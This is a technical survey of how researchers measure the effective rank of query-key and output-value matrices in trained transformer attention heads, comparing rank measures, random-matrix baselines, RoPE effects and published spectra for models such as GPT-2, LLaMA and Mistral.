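# Effective rank of query-key and output-value products in trained transformers

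## The two matrix products in an attention head and the ways to count their rank

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of d numbers for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them. The running sum at a token is called the residual stream, and d is its width. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case, has a width of 768. Many models with seven or eight billion parameters have a width of 4,096.

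Information passes between tokens only in the attention layers, each of which contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give each token in view, then copies some information from the tokens with high weight. The query-key (QK) matrix describes the first step, and the output-value (OV) matrix describes the second. Both are d × d, but the architecture limits each to a small number of independent directions, at most the head dimension d_h, which is usually 64 or 128.

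How much of this allowed rank trained heads use is an empirical question. It matters to engineers who want to shrink models, because they could delete unused directions, and to researchers who try to work out from the weights what a head does. Published answers differ a great deal, partly because papers count rank in different ways.

### From queries and keys to two matrices

The residual-stream vector at token i is x_i, which has d dimensions. An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, have d_h rows and d columns and project x_i down to a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. Token i's score for token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of d_h. For each token i, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights A_ij that add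 up to 1 over j. The head averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix, W_O, which has d rows and d_h columns, maps the average back to d dimensions.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote these steps so that queries, keys and values drop out. Substituting the definitions gives

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_h

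output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The product in the first bracket is the QK matrix and the product in the second is the OV matrix. The QK matrix determines the attention scores. The OV matrix determines what the head writes for a token it attends to, regardless of how much weight that token gets. This rewriting is for analysis and not for running the model, because the products are larger than their factors. In GPT-2 small, each product has 589,824 entries, while its two factors together have 98,304.

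*Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first product the kernel attention matrix, and McCormick (2025) calls the two products the pattern projection and the message projection. Some papers write W_Kᵀ W_Q and others write W_Qᵀ W_K, but these are transposes of each other, so they have the same rank and singular values.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. The QK matrix first applies W_K, which reduces a vector to d_h numbers, and then W_Qᵀ, which expands those to d numbers. Since the outputs are linear functions of only d_h numbers, they span at most d_h directions. The OV matrix has the same bottleneck at the value vector, which also has d_h numbers. In GPT-2 small, d_h is 64 and d is 768, so both matrices have rank at most 64. On the key side of any one head, a token's vector can therefore change within a subspace of at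 least 704 dimensions without changing any of that head's scores.

"Low-rank" can therefore mean two things. Elhage and colleagues call both products low-rank because 64 is small next to 768, which is true of every head by design, even one with random weights. The term can also mean that a trained head uses many fewer than its 64 available directions, and whether heads do this is an open question. Ordinary rank can't answer it, because training almost never reduces a direction's strength to exactly zero, and a strength of one millionth counts as much as a strength of ten. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) gives this sensitivity to small perturbations as its reason for using a graded measure instead.

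### Why the product and not its factors

A model file holds W_Q and W_K separately, and it would be simpler to measure them that way. The trouble is that their individual spectra are partly arbitrary. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, states the rule for the QK side. Take any invertible matrix B with d_h rows and columns, replace W_K by B W_K, and replace W_Q by the inverse transpose of B times W_Q. In the product, B meets its own inverse and cancels:

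W_Qᵀ B⁻¹ B W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

The same is true of the OV product. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that multiplying W_O by an invertible matrix and W_V by its inverse leaves their product unchanged.

Multiplying the first row of W_Q by 1,000 and dividing the first row of W_K by 1,000 leaves every attention score, and so the model's output, unchanged. But W_Q now has one very large singular value, and several of the measures below would put its rank close to 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises this objection to published comparisons of heads. Singular values computed from the raw key matrices of two heads depend on each head's internal basis, unless each matrix is first replaced by an orthonormal basis for its span. The subspaces of the residual stream that these matrices span do not depend on the internal basis.

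Training favours some of the equivalent versions over others, which weakens the objection a little. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove that a penalty on the squared size of the weights pulls the two factors towards a balanced state, in which both have the same singular values, equal to the square roots of the product's. In a well-balanced model, the spectrum of W_Q therefore carries information about the QK matrix, but it is flatter, so an effective rank computed from W_Q is still not the effective rank of the product. If the product has singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1, each factor has about 2.83, 2, 1.41 and 1.

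Rotary position encoding (RoPE), used in recent models, complicates the algebra. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before the head compares them. This rotation sits between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so the QK matrix varies with the distance between tokens. Bento shows that RoPE also restricts the free choice of basis to a rotation and a rescaling within each two-dimensional plane it rotates. RoPE has neither effect on the OV matrix, because position enters only through the attention weights.

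In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each query head still has its own QK matrix, formed from its own W_Q and the shared W_K, with rank at most d_h. But all the QK matrices in a group act on keys through the same subspace of at most d_h dimensions, so a study that reports a figure for "every head" in such a model is counting matrices that are not independent.

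### Singular values as channels

The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix M into a sum of the simplest possible pieces:

M = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + σ₃ u₃ v₃ᵀ + …

The u vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the v vectors. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ … are the singular values, and the list of them is the spectrum. A QK or OV matrix has at most d_h nonzero singular values.

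Each term is one channel. In an OV matrix, channel k takes the component of the incoming vector along v_k, multiplies it by σ_k and writes the result along u_k. No other channel reads that direction or writes to that one. A QK matrix has two vectors to read and nothing to write, and its channel k adds

σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

to the score, before the division by √d_h. The contribution is large when the attending token has a large component along u_k and the other token has a large one along v_k. Suppose u₁ happened to mark verbs and v₁ plural nouns. Then this channel would raise the score of plural nouns wherever the attending token is a verb. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, describes the decomposition as a division of the head's capacity into d_h channels, and capacity is the right word. A singular value gives the strength of a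 channel for an input of length 1 that points straight along it. It leaves out how often the residual stream points that way.

A QK channel can also have a large singular value but no effect on the attention weights. Softmax weights do not change when the same number is added to every score in a row, and channel k adds such a constant if v_k · x_j is the same for all tokens j. Bento acknowledges this weakness in weight-based measures and expects weight decay to keep such components small, since they add to the weights without any benefit. Lee removes the constant when working with scores from real text, by subtracting the mean of each row. A spectrum computed from the weights alone cannot be corrected this way, because identifying the constant components requires text.

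The decomposition also gives the best approximation of M by a matrix of rank r. By the Eckart–Young theorem (1936), keeping the r channels with the largest singular values and deleting the rest minimizes the sum of squared differences between the entries of M and those of the approximation. The remaining error equals the sum of the squared singular values of the deleted channels. For example, if the singular values are 8, 4, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. Keeping two channels leaves an error of 4 + 1 = 5, or about 6% of the total.

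Truncated SVD gives the best rank-r approximation to the matrix, but that doesn't guarantee the least harm to the model's predictions. Keeping a different set of r singular directions, or r directions that aren't singular directions, may do less harm to the text the model produces. Some methods therefore use sample data to choose what to delete.

### Getting the spectrum without the large matrix

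For a model with thousands of heads it would be slow to build every d-by-d product and decompose it. There is no need to. The squared singular values of M are the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which for the QK matrix is W_Kᵀ W_Q W_Qᵀ W_K. For any two matrices of suitable shape, XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Moving W_Kᵀ from the front of the chain to the back therefore gives a much smaller matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues:

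C = (W_Q W_Qᵀ)(W_K W_Kᵀ)

C is a d_h × d_h matrix, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the singular values of the QK matrix. For the OV product, the corresponding matrix is (W_Oᵀ W_O)(W_V W_Vᵀ). Yang and colleagues use the QK version. By their count, the number of operations grows with d_h² × d, compared with d³ for direct computation. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with d = 3,584 and d_h = 128, that is about 59 million operations per head instead of 46 billion.

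Squaring loses precision. In single-precision arithmetic, singular values below roughly a three-thousandth of the largest are lost to rounding error, and some eigenvalues can come out slightly negative. The algorithm from Yang and colleagues sets the negative ones to zero. Lee avoids squaring by using a QR factorization, which splits a tall matrix into a matrix of perpendicular unit columns and a small triangular matrix. The perpendicular columns do not affect the singular values, so Lee can multiply the two small triangular matrices and decompose the result. The tiny values rarely matter for the measures that follow, but they matter a good deal when checking whether the smallest singular values are really zero.

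Swapping the factors of the QK matrix itself is an incorrect version of the shortcut. It gives another small matrix, W_K W_Qᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the QK matrix but different singular values, and these change with the head's internal basis. In a correction to their 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues report a similar bug in their software, which reordered the factors before computing a norm that depends on singular values. The error made one diagram incorrect and hid some of the interaction between heads in a two-layer model.

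Two studies of the same model can also get different results because they handle layer normalization differently. Before a head reads the residual stream, the model rescales each vector and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. Researchers can fold these gains into W_Q, W_K and W_V, as Elhage and colleagues recommend, or leave them out. The choice changes the singular values of the products, but their rank is at most d_h either way.

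### Four ways to turn a spectrum into a number

Sixty-four singular values per head are too many to compare across a thousand heads, so most studies report one summary figure. Four are common.

The entropy effective rank comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly and so suits numerical optimization. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The effective rank is e^H, where H = −Σ p_k log p_k is the Shannon entropy of the shares, with natural logarithms. They prove that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only when exactly one singular value is nonzero, and the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Rescaling, transposing or rotating the matrix doesn't change it.

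The threshold rank is the smallest number of singular values, counted from the largest down, whose squares add up to a stated share of the sum of all the squares, usually 90%. By the Eckart–Young theorem, if the 90% threshold rank is r, the best rank-r approximation has a squared error of at most 10% of that sum.

Kobayashi and colleagues use a pseudo-rank, which is the number of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum, divided by the total number of singular values. Because the singular values are not squared, small ones count for much more than they would in a measure that squares them. The score also depends on which singular values are included in the total number. A GPT-2 head can score up to 1 if only the 64 values that can differ from zero are included, but no more than 0.083 if all 768 are.

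The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and rises as the others grow relative to the largest. It is useful because small perturbations barely change it, but it depends disproportionately on the largest singular value.

These measures can give very different ranks for the same head, even when each is calculated correctly. If a head has four channels with singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1, the squares sum to 85, so the stable rank is 85/64 = 1.33. The first channel holds 64/85, or 75%, of the squared total and the first two hold 94%, so the 90% threshold rank is 2. The shares for the entropy are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, which give an entropy of 1.137 and an effective rank of e^1.137 = 3.12. The first three values make up 14/15, or 93%, of the plain sum, which is just short of the 95% threshold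 for the pseudo-rank, so the pseudo-rank is 4.

The measures differ more for larger spectra. The table adds two artificial heads with 64 channels, one in which all channels are equally strong and one in which a single channel is ten times as strong as each of the others.

| Measure | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 64 equal values | One value of 10 and 63 of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.33 | 64 | 1.63 |
| 90% threshold rank | 2 | 58 | 48 |
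| Entropy effective rank | 3.12 | 64 | 53.3 |
| Pseudo-rank | 4 of 4 | 61 of 64 | 61 of 64 |

Even a flat spectrum has a 90% threshold rank of 58, because 58 of 64 equal channels hold at least 90% of the total. A threshold rank of 50 is therefore closer to full use than it looks. The last column describes a head with one dominant channel and a long, even tail. Its stable rank reflects almost only the dominant channel, while its pseudo-rank is the same as for the flat spectrum. The stable rank is never larger than the entropy effective rank of the same spectrum. A stable rank of 5 in one paper and an entropy effective rank of 40 in another may therefore describe identical heads.

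None of the four measures depends on the overall scale of the matrix. This is mostly harmless for an OV matrix, but scale is important for a QK matrix because multiplying all scores by ten makes the softmax far more selective without changing any of these ranks.

Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Roy and Vetterli use "effective rank" for the entropy formula, as do Yang and colleagues, who also found that ranking heads by stable rank instead picks out a much less useful set. Lee uses "effective rank" for the threshold rank. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) uses it for a fifth quantity, the square of the summed singular values divided by the sum of their squares, which is 2.65 for the four-channel head. That paper applies the measure to separate query, key and value weights. Kobayashi and colleagues shorten "pseudo-rank" to "rank" for most of their paper.

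The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measured the tables of attention weights that GPT-2 produces on texts of 1,024 tokens. These tables are softmax outputs, not QK or OV matrices, but the measures are calculated the same way. The paper compared them with artificial tables made by placing the singular values of the scores on a diagonal and applying the same softmax. The real tables had a much lower stable rank than the artificial ones (a median of 1.18 against 27.51) but a much higher effective rank (314 against 95). A claim that one set of matrices has lower rank than another, or that one model's heads use less of the rank available to them than another's, therefore has no definite meaning unless the reader knows which measure was used and on which matrix.

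## Singular value spectra read from the weights

The most direct evidence about rank comes from computing the singular values of each head's products from the trained weights, which requires no input text. Lee did this for the QK matrices of five models. The table gives the median across each model's heads. The rank columns give threshold ranks, and the top direction's share is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all squared singular values.

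| Model | Query heads | d_h | Top direction's share | 80% rank | 90% rank | 99% rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 64 | 5% | 40 | 49 | 61 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 512 | 64 | 6% | 29 | 38 | 54 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 672 | 128 | 4% | 57 | 75 | 107 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 576 | 128 | 4% | 53 | 70 | 104 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 128 | 4% | 50 | 66 | 102 |

Lee's abstract reports a total of 5,888 KV heads, but the counts in the paper's list of models add up to 2,928. Those are counts of query heads, since Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 query heads each. The number of KV heads would be even smaller, because several query heads share one KV head. The discrepancy should not affect the medians for individual models.

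Lee describes all five spectra as flat and concludes that no fixed low-rank projection can capture most of what a head is able to compute. (Attention scores on real text are far more concentrated, with 2 to 11 directions enough for 90%.) But every model in the table has a 90% rank below that of a perfectly flat spectrum, which would be 58 out of 64 or 116 out of 128. Training doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because random matrices fall short too.

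### The random baseline

Before training, the entries of W_Q and W_K are independent random numbers, usually Gaussian. A head's singular values are already unequal at this stage. In GPT-2, the 64 rows of W_K start as random vectors in 768 dimensions that are only roughly perpendicular to one another, so the matrix stretches some directions more than others.

The Marchenko–Pastur law (1967) describes the result for a single random matrix. Write c for d_h/d, and scale the matrix so that its squared singular values λ have mean 1. As the matrix grows with c fixed, these values fill the interval from λ₋ = (1 − √c)² to λ₊ = (1 + √c)² with density

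ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcλ)

Their variance is c. In GPT-2, c is 1/12, so the squared singular values of an untrained W_K run from about 0.51 to 1.66.

A QK matrix is a product of two such matrices, and its spectrum is wider. Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of (W_Q W_Qᵀ)(W_K W_Kᵀ). Each bracket has eigenvalues with mean 1 and mean square 1 + c. The two factors are independent, so the eigenvectors of one bracket have no relation to those of the other, and for large matrices the mean square of the product's eigenvalues is

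(1 + c) + (1 + c) − 1 = 1 + 2c

The variance is therefore 2c, or 2d_h/d, which is 0.17 for GPT-2. The interval widens to about 0.38 to 2.04.

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an undated blog post marked as work in progress, checks this by simulation. Random products with GPT-2's dimensions gave a spectrum of roughly the Marchenko–Pastur shape, but with an upper edge beyond the limit for a single matrix. The difference is greatest when both factors are square. Hayase, Collins and Karakida point out in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that the product then follows a different law, from the Fuss–Catalan family. The product's largest squared singular value is 6.75 times the mean, compared with 4 times for a single square matrix. Applying the single-matrix limits to a QK product will therefore misclassify some random singular values as outliers.

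The same theory predicts the values an untrained head would have in Lee's table. The figures for random heads below are approximate and assume independent Gaussian factors with each model's dimensions.

| Model | 90% rank, trained | 90% rank, random | Top share, trained | Top share, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49 | 52 | 5% | 3.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 38 | 55 | 6% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 75 | 108 | 4% | 1.3% |
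| Qwen-2.5-3B | 70 | 105 | 4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 109 | 4% | 1.2% |

By this comparison, only GPT-2 has a nearly random spectrum. The median head in the other four models needs about a third fewer directions than an untrained head would, and its top direction is two to three times as strong as expected by chance. Lee's word "flat" is fair in the sense that deleting most of the directions would lose a lot, but it is misleading if it suggests that training has not changed the spectrum.

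*SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026), a paper on compressing stored keys, independently measures the QK matrices of all 1,024 heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The median stable rank is 27.7 of 128, and the median 99% threshold rank is 106. A random head with the same dimensions would have a stable rank of about 81. Stable rank is 1 divided by the top direction's share, so Lee's 4% corresponds to a stable rank of about 25. This is close to Zhang's medians of 26.8 for Llama-3.2-3B, 27.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Mistral-7B.

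Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, found much lower 90% ranks in three other models. The mean was 21.2 of 64 in SmolLM2-135M, 20.0 of 64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70.2 of 256 in Gemma 3-4B. These are roughly 30% of the head dimension, while Lee's medians are between 52% and 77%. The two papers have no model in common, so their results can't separate the effect of the models from that of the method. For example, Qasim and colleagues plot one point per KV head, while Lee counts query heads.

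Model size alone cannot explain these differences. SmolLM2-135M is about as large as GPT-2 but has a far more concentrated spectrum. It was also trained on far more text, and some evidence suggests that this matters. *Diffract* (2026) tracked the spectra of the separate attention matrices in a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining. The spectra matched the Marchenko–Pastur law at initialization and had heavy tails after 20 billion tokens. From 100 billion tokens onwards, they also had outliers and several narrow peaks, and some layers had a much lower effective rank than the rest.

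Rank changes much less in shorter training runs. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked a 12-layer model over 30,000 steps, using the full projection matrices with all heads stacked. The 99% threshold rank fell from about 590 at initialization to between 550 and 575, a drop of 3 to 7%. The low rank was mostly there from the start, but the final figure alone could easily make it look like a result of training.

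### Variation between heads and layers

Lee reports only medians, and individual heads vary a good deal around them. The blog post on singular value structure plots every head in GPT-2 and compares two. Head 6 in layer 7 looks almost random, with its 64 squared singular values in one compact group that deviates only slightly at the upper edge. In head 0 of layer 1, about four values are well above the other sixty or so, which form a separate group. Both heads have a clear gap between the smallest of the 64 values and the 704 zeros imposed by the architecture.

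In the post's measurements, most GPT-2 heads resemble the random-looking one, with participation ratios close to the random prediction. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the λ values divided by the sum of their squares. It equals d_h for a flat spectrum and about d_h/(1 + 2d_h/d) for a random one, which is about 55 in GPT-2, where d_h = 64. The exceptions are mainly in the earliest layers, where the largest values are highest and, in some heads, the smallest are lowest. In a minority of these heads, the gap above zero closes and the spectrum tails off like a power law. Within layer 0, the twelve heads range from nearly random to dominated by one or two directions.

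The post also says that the largest squared singular value is only about 4 times the smallest in most GPT-2 heads. This seems inconsistent with the other evidence. A random head would have a ratio of about 5.4, and Lee's median figures imply a ratio of at least 15, because the top direction holds 5% of the total and the last three together hold at most 1%. The post's figure most likely refers to unsquared singular values, since the square root of 15 is just under 4.

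In GPT-2 medium and some models in EleutherAI's Pythia suite, the same ratio is in the millions. Some directions in those heads may be effectively dead, or their singular values may be rounding error. The author leaves the question open. Threshold rank and stable rank can't settle it, because a few dead directions would hardly change either measure.

Participation ratios are lower in larger models, most clearly within Pythia, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The random prediction instead rises as a fraction of d_h, from 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.95 in the largest, because d_h/d shrinks as models get wider. The raw ratios therefore understate how much further the larger models are from a random spectrum.

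A few heads have extremely low rank, which a model-wide average of 70 does not show. Of the 136 points that Qasim and colleagues plot for Gemma 3-4B, three have a 90% rank of 10 or less out of 256, and one of these, in layer 0, has a rank of 1. All three of their models have heads close to rank 1 in layer 0.

Spectra also differ in overall shape. When each head's squared singular values are scaled to mean 1, clustering sorts the heads of the Qwen3 models into groups whose average histograms closely follow gamma distributions, a two-parameter family of skewed curves. This holds for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The number of groups, usually six, is chosen to keep plots readable, and it is not known whether the groups differ in function. How the spread of the squared singular values changes with depth depends on the model family. In Mistral 7B it declines almost steadily from the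 first layer to the last, while in Qwen3-14B it peaks once, around layers 18 and 19.

### What a flat spectrum shows about learning

*Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) studies the separate weight matrices of BERT and Llama models, treating the random spectrum as a zero-information hypothesis. Freshly initialized weights agree with random matrix theory, and deviations after training show where the model has stored information. This is a sound way to find learned structure, but a spectrum that matches the theory does not show that a head has learned nothing.

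Singular values measure the strength of each channel but not what the channel reads. For example, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token might have a QK matrix that compares two tokens on 64 features and gives every match the same weight. All 64 singular values would then be equal, which is flatter than a random spectrum, even though training had determined every direction. The random-looking head in layer 7 of GPT-2 could likewise have 64 well-chosen directions of similar strength, and its spectrum alone can't rule this out.

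Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, tested whether the random-looking part of the spectrum matters. They split the singular values of each attention projection matrix in Mistral-7B into outliers and a bulk that fits the Marchenko–Pastur law. Setting the outliers to zero brought the model close to chance on three standard question-answering benchmarks. Setting the same number of bulk values to zero did less damage, but not a negligible amount. Performance on these benchmarks therefore depends mostly on the outliers, but also on the bulk. The experiment used the separate projection matrices rather than the QK and OV products. The spectra of the separate matrices depend partly on an arbitrary choice of basis, so the exact split might be different for the products.

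The lower end of the spectrum can also contain learned structure. *Small Singular Values Matter*, a later version of the work by Staats and colleagues, reports clear departures from the prediction for a random matrix among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Wherever the spectrum departs from the prediction, the singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of the model's activations.

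*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) analyses a theoretical model that suggests one way outliers and a bulk can arise together. The model is a single head that uses the same weights for queries and keys and trains on synthetic data. The researchers derive its full distribution of singular values, which includes isolated outliers. When the strengths of the directions to be learned follow a power law, training recovers the directions one after another. If real heads learn in the same way, a bulk could include directions that the head has yet to learn properly. However, the model is much simpler than a real transformer, and the researchers claim only qualitative agreement with real transformers.

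Random heads share some properties that look like signs of learning. Zhang reports that QK matrices are extremely non-normal, meaning their eigenvalues are much smaller than their singular values. On Henrici's index, which runs from 0 for a normal matrix to 1, the medians for four standard models are between 0.975 and 0.984. A random product with the dimensions of LLaMA-3.1-8B would score about 0.99, because its queries and keys read almost unrelated subspaces of the residual stream. Trained heads are, if anything, slightly closer to normal. Eigenvalues are therefore a poor substitute for singular values when measuring the rank of these matrices.

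### Output-value matrices

All the threshold ranks above are for QK matrices. Researchers have measured OV matrices much less, and there seems to be no published table of OV ranks to compare with Lee's. The random baseline is the same for both, since the OV product has the same shape as the QK product.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) provides the best direct comparison, computing pseudo-ranks for both products in OLMo-2-1B and in models with the Llama 2 architecture. Both products are close to full rank in OLMo-2-1B trained with the usual weight decay of 0.1, and in the fully trained public version of that model. Under heavier weight decay, the OV product stays closer to full rank than the QK product.

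However, "close to full rank" is a weak claim, because the pseudo-rank gives a lot of weight to small singular values. A random head with OLMo-2-1B's dimensions would score about 0.93, and a spectrum with several strong outliers could score nearly as high. This may be why the paper finds no fall in rank with longer training, while *Diffract* finds outliers appearing after 100 billion tokens. The papers also used different models and matrices.

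Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, report that every query, key, value and output matrix in GPT-2 small has full rank, 64, so every QK and OV product in the model also has rank 64, the maximum possible. The average effective rank of the individual matrices is also close to 64. Some heads have matrices with lower effective rank, especially output matrices, which might suggest that OV products have more concentrated spectra than QK products.

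The results of Dewage and colleagues suggest the opposite. Across 11 models, query matrices have the most outlier singular values. In models with grouped-query attention, the singular values of value matrices do not divide cleanly into outliers and bulk. But the spectrum of the OV product depends on how the value and output matrices align, and neither study of the individual matrices measures that.

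Some papers compute OV spectra for other purposes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outliers*, calculate the entropy of the singular values of both products for each head, after reweighting them, but combine the results into one score per layer, which they use to set how many bits the layer's weights get. Millidge and Black (2022), who studied single OV directions, note that the singular values decline slowly. On this evidence, the singular values of OV matrices look at least as spread out as those of QK matrices. That conclusion rests mostly on one lenient measure in billion-parameter models, and measuring threshold ranks for OV matrices could overturn it.

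### Rotary position encoding: one QK matrix for each distance

For GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream before the first layer, one QK matrix per head is the whole story. In models with RoPE, the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K describes only the special case of distance zero. RoPE rotates the d_h coordinates of a query or key in pairs, each by an angle proportional to the token's position. In Zhang's notation, a query at position i and a key at position j = i − Δ meet through a rotation matrix R(−Δ), which gives the head one QK matrix for each distance Δ:

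M(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(−Δ) W_K

Every matrix in this family has rank at most d_h. A rotation is invertible, so if W_Q and W_K both have full rank, M(Δ) has rank exactly d_h at every distance. The subspaces also stay the same across distances, since every M(Δ) acts on queries through the subspace defined by W_Q and on keys through the one defined by W_K.

With RoPE, the singular values of the query-key product can change with the distance between tokens. Take a head with d_h = 2, where W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ are both diagonal with entries 4 and 1. At distance zero, the strong direction of the query lines up with the strong direction of the key, and the singular values are 4 and 1. At a distance where RoPE makes a quarter turn, each strong direction lines up with a weak one, and both singular values are 2. The stable rank rises from 1.06 to 2 with the same weights. The product of the singular values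 is 4 in both cases, since a rotation does not change the determinant.

Real heads have 32 or 64 such pairs. With the common base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by about one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. The slow pairs barely move over a few hundred tokens, so their part of the spectrum stays almost the same. The fast pairs go through many full turns, so any alignment between query and key at distance zero is repeatedly lost and regained.

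The weight spectra from Lee, Zhang, and Qasim and colleagues all use the unrotated product, so strictly they describe the score that a token gives itself. Lee applies RoPE when computing scores on real text, so for the RoPE models that comparison is between weights without rotation and scores with it. Including the rotation would make no difference for a random head, because a rotated Gaussian matrix has the same statistics as the original. It could matter for a trained head, and it may or may not also change which heads rank lowest.

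How a model applies RoPE may also affect the spectrum its weights develop. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked the QK spectrum during pretraining in three designs. In standard attention and in a version that compresses keys and values after applying RoPE, particular layers developed sharp, persistent outliers early on, and the rank in those layers collapsed at the same time. The third design, which confines RoPE to a small part of the vector that all heads share, kept a broad spectrum throughout.

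### Shared keys and values

For models with grouped-query attention, studies usually repeat each key matrix for all the query heads that share it, then form one QK matrix per query head. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, a companion post on GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA and Mistral weights, uses this method. It gives Mistral-7B 1,024 QK matrices, built from only 256 distinct key matrices that are each shared by four query heads.

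If one direction dominates a shared key matrix, it tends to dominate all four QK matrices in the group. A fair estimate of the uncertainty in a median for Mistral-7B would therefore come from resampling whole groups rather than single heads.

Sharing also limits the group as a whole. The four heads' shared key matrix can read at most 128 directions of the residual stream, whereas four separate key matrices could read up to 512. The heads also share values, so the same limit applies to the directions that their OV matrices read. Each head still has its own query and output matrices, so the group can use up to 512 directions on the query side and write to up to 512.

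When attention heads share keys and values, their separate queries seem to make up for much of the lost variety. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) compared models with 128 million parameters and six heads per layer, using an effective rank that measures how much the heads differ from one another. This effective rank was 82.4% of the maximum with standard attention and 78.4% when all the heads shared one set of keys and values. Because it measures differences between heads, it cannot show whether sharing keys raises or lowers the rank within each head.

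## How many directions real text uses

A head's weights determine how strongly it would respond to each direction of the residual stream, but not how much the tokens of a text differ along that direction. To find out how many directions matter in practice, researchers run text through a model and compute the spectrum of the attention scores, the queries and keys, or the attention layers' outputs.

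### Directions that softmax ignores

Suppose a head has two QK channels, and one token attends to three keys. All three keys have the same component along the direction channel A reads, so A adds 6 to every score. Channel B is weaker, but the amount it adds differs between keys.

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by channel A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Added by channel B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 8 | 7 | 6 |
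| Attention weight | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Deleting A leaves scores of 2, 1 and 0 but doesn't change the attention weights, because A multiplied each exponential and their sum by the same factor, e⁶, which cancels. Deleting B gives every key a third of the attention. Judged by the size of the scores, A looks far more important, even though only B affects the attention weights.

Subtracting the mean of each row removes such constants. In the example the mean is 7, and the centred scores are 1, 0 and −1. For a whole text, if k̄ is the average of all the keys, centring gives

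centred score(i, j) = q_i · (k_j − k̄) / √d_h

Centring the scores is therefore the same as subtracting the average key from every key. Lee gives d_h + 1 as the maximum rank of the centred matrix, but by this formula the maximum is still d_h. Centring keeps any component that all the *queries* share, as it should, because that component makes every token attend more to the same keys.

Without centring, even a complete list of a score matrix's singular values is a poor guide to attention. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* gives two score matrices as an example. For a text of 1,024 tokens, one has 0.0135 in every cell, and the other has 13.86 in the top left cell and 0 everywhere else. Both have a single nonzero singular value, 13.86. With no causal mask, the first matrix gives uniform attention, while in the second the first token puts 99.9% of its attention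 on itself. Centring turns the first matrix into zeros but not the second.

### Scores within one text

Lee measured centred scores in the same five models whose QK spectra appear in the previous section. The inputs were 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. For each head and passage, Lee computed the queries and keys, applied RoPE in the models that use it, computed the score matrix and centred its rows. The table gives medians over all heads and passages.

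| Model | d_h | Top direction's share | 80% rank | 90% rank | 95% rank | 99% rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 72% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 43% | 5 | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 42% | 5 | 11 | 18 | 39 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 41% | 5 | 11 | 17 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 46% | 5 | 10 | 17 | 38 |

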